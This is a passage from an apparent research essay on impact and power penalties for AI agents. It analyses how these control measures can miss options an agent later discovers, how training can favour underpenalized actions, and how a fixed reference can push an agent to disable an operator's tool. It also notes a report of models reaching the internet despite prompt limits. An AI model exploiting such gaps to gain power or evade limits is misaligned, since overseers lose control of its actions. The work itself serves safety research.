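The penalty also misses options that the agent discovers later. Suppose the agent keeps the credential on Monday and learns about the browser on Tuesday. Using the credential immediately is now worth 0.8, and waiting one step is worth 0.797 because the agent can still use it afterwards, so the scaled difference is 0.004. The penalty never covers the rise from 0.2 to 0.8, because the agent did not foresee the gain on Monday and on Tuesday had the credential whatever it did next. The agent can now use the credential deliberately.

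The reply also assumes that the agent plans with the same estimates that determine the penalty. In SafeLife, the policy kept learning after the researchers froze the auxiliary network, so it could in principle have learned to use an option that the network undervalued. Training would favour actions whose penalty is too small, because they yield more reward than equally useful actions with the correct penalty.

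None of these experiments added a new option after the agent had learned its estimates, so they cannot show how often either kind of gain would occur. The argument against the reply is based on how the formula works.

### Updating the estimates

The obvious remedy is to estimate the Q-values again after every change. In the credential example, this works if the agent explores with both the browser and the credential. Learning the values took 6,000 episodes for a small grid and a million steps for SafeLife, and a real agent would have to learn what a credential opens by trying to log in. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent can make serious mistakes during training, because the penalty only affects the policy it eventually learns. Developers could let the agent explore a copy of the environment, but a copy may lack some of the real system's options. They also won't know to estimate the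 values again when a user finds a better prompt or the agent installs a program for itself.

Designers could also include the agent's tools in the description of its state. The agent would then have separate estimates of the value of keeping a credential when it has a browser and when it does not, so it could not mistake an old estimate for a current one. If the agent installed a tool itself, the change would appear as an effect of its action. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) similarly includes descriptions of all active subagents in the state.

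Recording which tools are present greatly increases the number of states. Ten tools that may each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, and the agent needs estimates for all of them. A table of Q-values would contain only starting values for a new combination, while a neural network would extrapolate from combinations in its training data. Designers could impose a large default penalty in unfamiliar states, but the agent would then avoid every new tool until someone had tested it. Recording tools in the state also misses any that nobody has listed, and it doesn't penalize the operator's gift, because the tool is present whether or not the agent acts.

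### Fixing the point of comparison

Designers could penalize the power an operator's tool adds by always comparing the agent with an approved reference scaffold. In the example, the reference value would stay at 0.2. After the operator installs the tool, every ordinary action leaves the agent at 0.8, which gives a scaled difference of 3 and a penalty of 2.01. Disabling the tool would return the agent to 0.2 and remove the penalty, so if the agent can still finish its task without the tool, its best choice is to disable what the operator installed. Measuring change from the starting state led to the same kind of interference in Turner and colleagues' work, where the agent stopped the pallet.

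A more limited change would fix only the denominator at 0.2 and keep comparing actions with inaction in the current setup. The tool would still go unpenalized, but a later gain of 0.1 would again have a scaled difference of 0.5 instead of 0.125. But a well-equipped agent's ordinary work may change its prospects greatly, and the penalty could then stop it from working at all. The SafeLife agent stopped moving when $\lambda$ was too high.

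### Limiting affordances directly

An operator can limit what the agent can do instead of estimating its power. In the example, the operator could make the credential expire when the task ends, or block the browser from the server with the records. The credential would then add nothing to the agent's power, whatever the agent believed about it.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such controls. Progent gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR blocks calls with effects that are hard to reverse. But an operator can't rely on a tool's own label, because under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, a label such as "read-only" is only advisory.

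Strict limits also rule out useful work, and they fail if the operator overlooks a route. An agent without a browser may still reach a website from a shell. In Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, Claude models could reach the internet although they were told in their prompts that they could not. An operator who misunderstands what the agent can do may therefore set limits that miss an option, just as a power penalty can miss one when the agent's estimates are out of date.

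Penalties for breaking specific rules also avoid the need to estimate power. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each step that breaks a rule, such as changing something before reading it. On computer terminal tasks, harmful actions by a model with 4 billion weights fell about sixfold. The model rarely completed these tasks with or without the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much useful work the rules prevent. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, agents kept high success rates and obeyed the rules in nearly every episode. These penalties can miss a new route to power if no rule covers it.

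### Outside estimators and language-model agents

The experiments with attainable-utility penalties in gridworlds and SafeLife used agents with small, fixed sets of actions, so applying their results to language models is an inference. A language-model agent with a shell can issue practically any command, sees only part of its environment, and does not normally calculate a Q-value for each action. To get Q-values, someone would have to ask the model for estimates or train another network to produce them.

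Nayebi proposes a version for language-model assistants that measures the effect of an action on what the assistant believes about the world. Let $b$ be its present belief about which state it is in, and $b'$ its predicted belief after the action. Each of $k$ auxiliary goals gives every state a score, and $\bar{u}_i(b)$ is the average score for goal $i$, weighted by how probable $b$ makes each state. The penalty is

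$$\frac{|\bar{u}_1(b')-\bar{u}_1(b)| + \dots + |\bar{u}_k(b')-\bar{u}_k(b)|}{k}$$

A possibility adds nothing to this sum if both beliefs assign it zero probability. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in a one-step game is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ measures how far the assistant's choices fall short of the best ones and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned objective for any course of events. An overlooked option can make that error large, in which case the theorem still holds but guarantees very little.

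Nayebi gives obedience priority over the impact penalty, so the assistant has to wait for a person's approval before it acts. This helps if the person knows what the credential opens. Nayebi also says extending the impact measure to tool-using agents that work for hours will require richer data.

Another option is to take the estimates from outside the agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have tested a penalty of this kind on language-model agents. The main model proposes actions and scores their usefulness, $U(s,a)$. Several overseers also score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for the action and for a safe default, $a_0$:

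$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The system picks the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda\Delta(s,a)$. Unlike the original method, it adjusts $\lambda$, raising it after a violation and lowering it after a safe step.

Overman and Bayati tried the system on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among the actions, and five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, acted as overseers. With a target rate of 10 percent, one avoidable violation raised $\lambda$ by 0.09 and each clean step lowered it by 0.01. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and the average reward from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent, but the reward fell from 435 to 332. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 decided what counted as a violation and which action was the safe default, so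 these results depend on that model's judgement. They also report that weaker models restrained a stronger coding agent.

These experiments show that a comparison with a safe default can restrain a language-model agent. They are weak evidence about power, because the overseers rated harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust instead of what the agent could achieve later. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that outside ratings can reflect other people's interests, whereas the original penalty protects the agent's own options.

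An outside estimator can overlook options too. Overman and Bayati prove that their system avoids every harmful action if $\lambda$ is at least $B/\kappa$, where $B$ is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the safe default, and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If the overseers' scoring errors add up to at most $\sigma$, the sufficient value rises to

$$\lambda = \frac{B}{\kappa^*-2\sigma}$$

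where $\kappa^*$ is the smallest penalty that error-free overseers would give a harmful action. With $B = 1$ and $\kappa^* = 0.5$, a $\lambda$ of 2 is enough if the scores contain no errors. With a total error of 0.2, the sufficient value is 10, and at 0.25 the guarantee disappears. If the overseers don't know that the agent has a browser, they may score keeping the credential the same as doing nothing. The penalty is then zero, and raising $\lambda$ has no effect.

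A stronger model might identify what the credential gives access to, but it might also assume the agent could carry out plans that only the stronger model could, and so block harmless actions. Outside estimates also require more computation. With five overseers and about five possible actions, the system in the MACHIAVELLI games needed about 25 scores at every step. Overman and Bayati note that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls the long-run rate of violations rather than the risk of each action.
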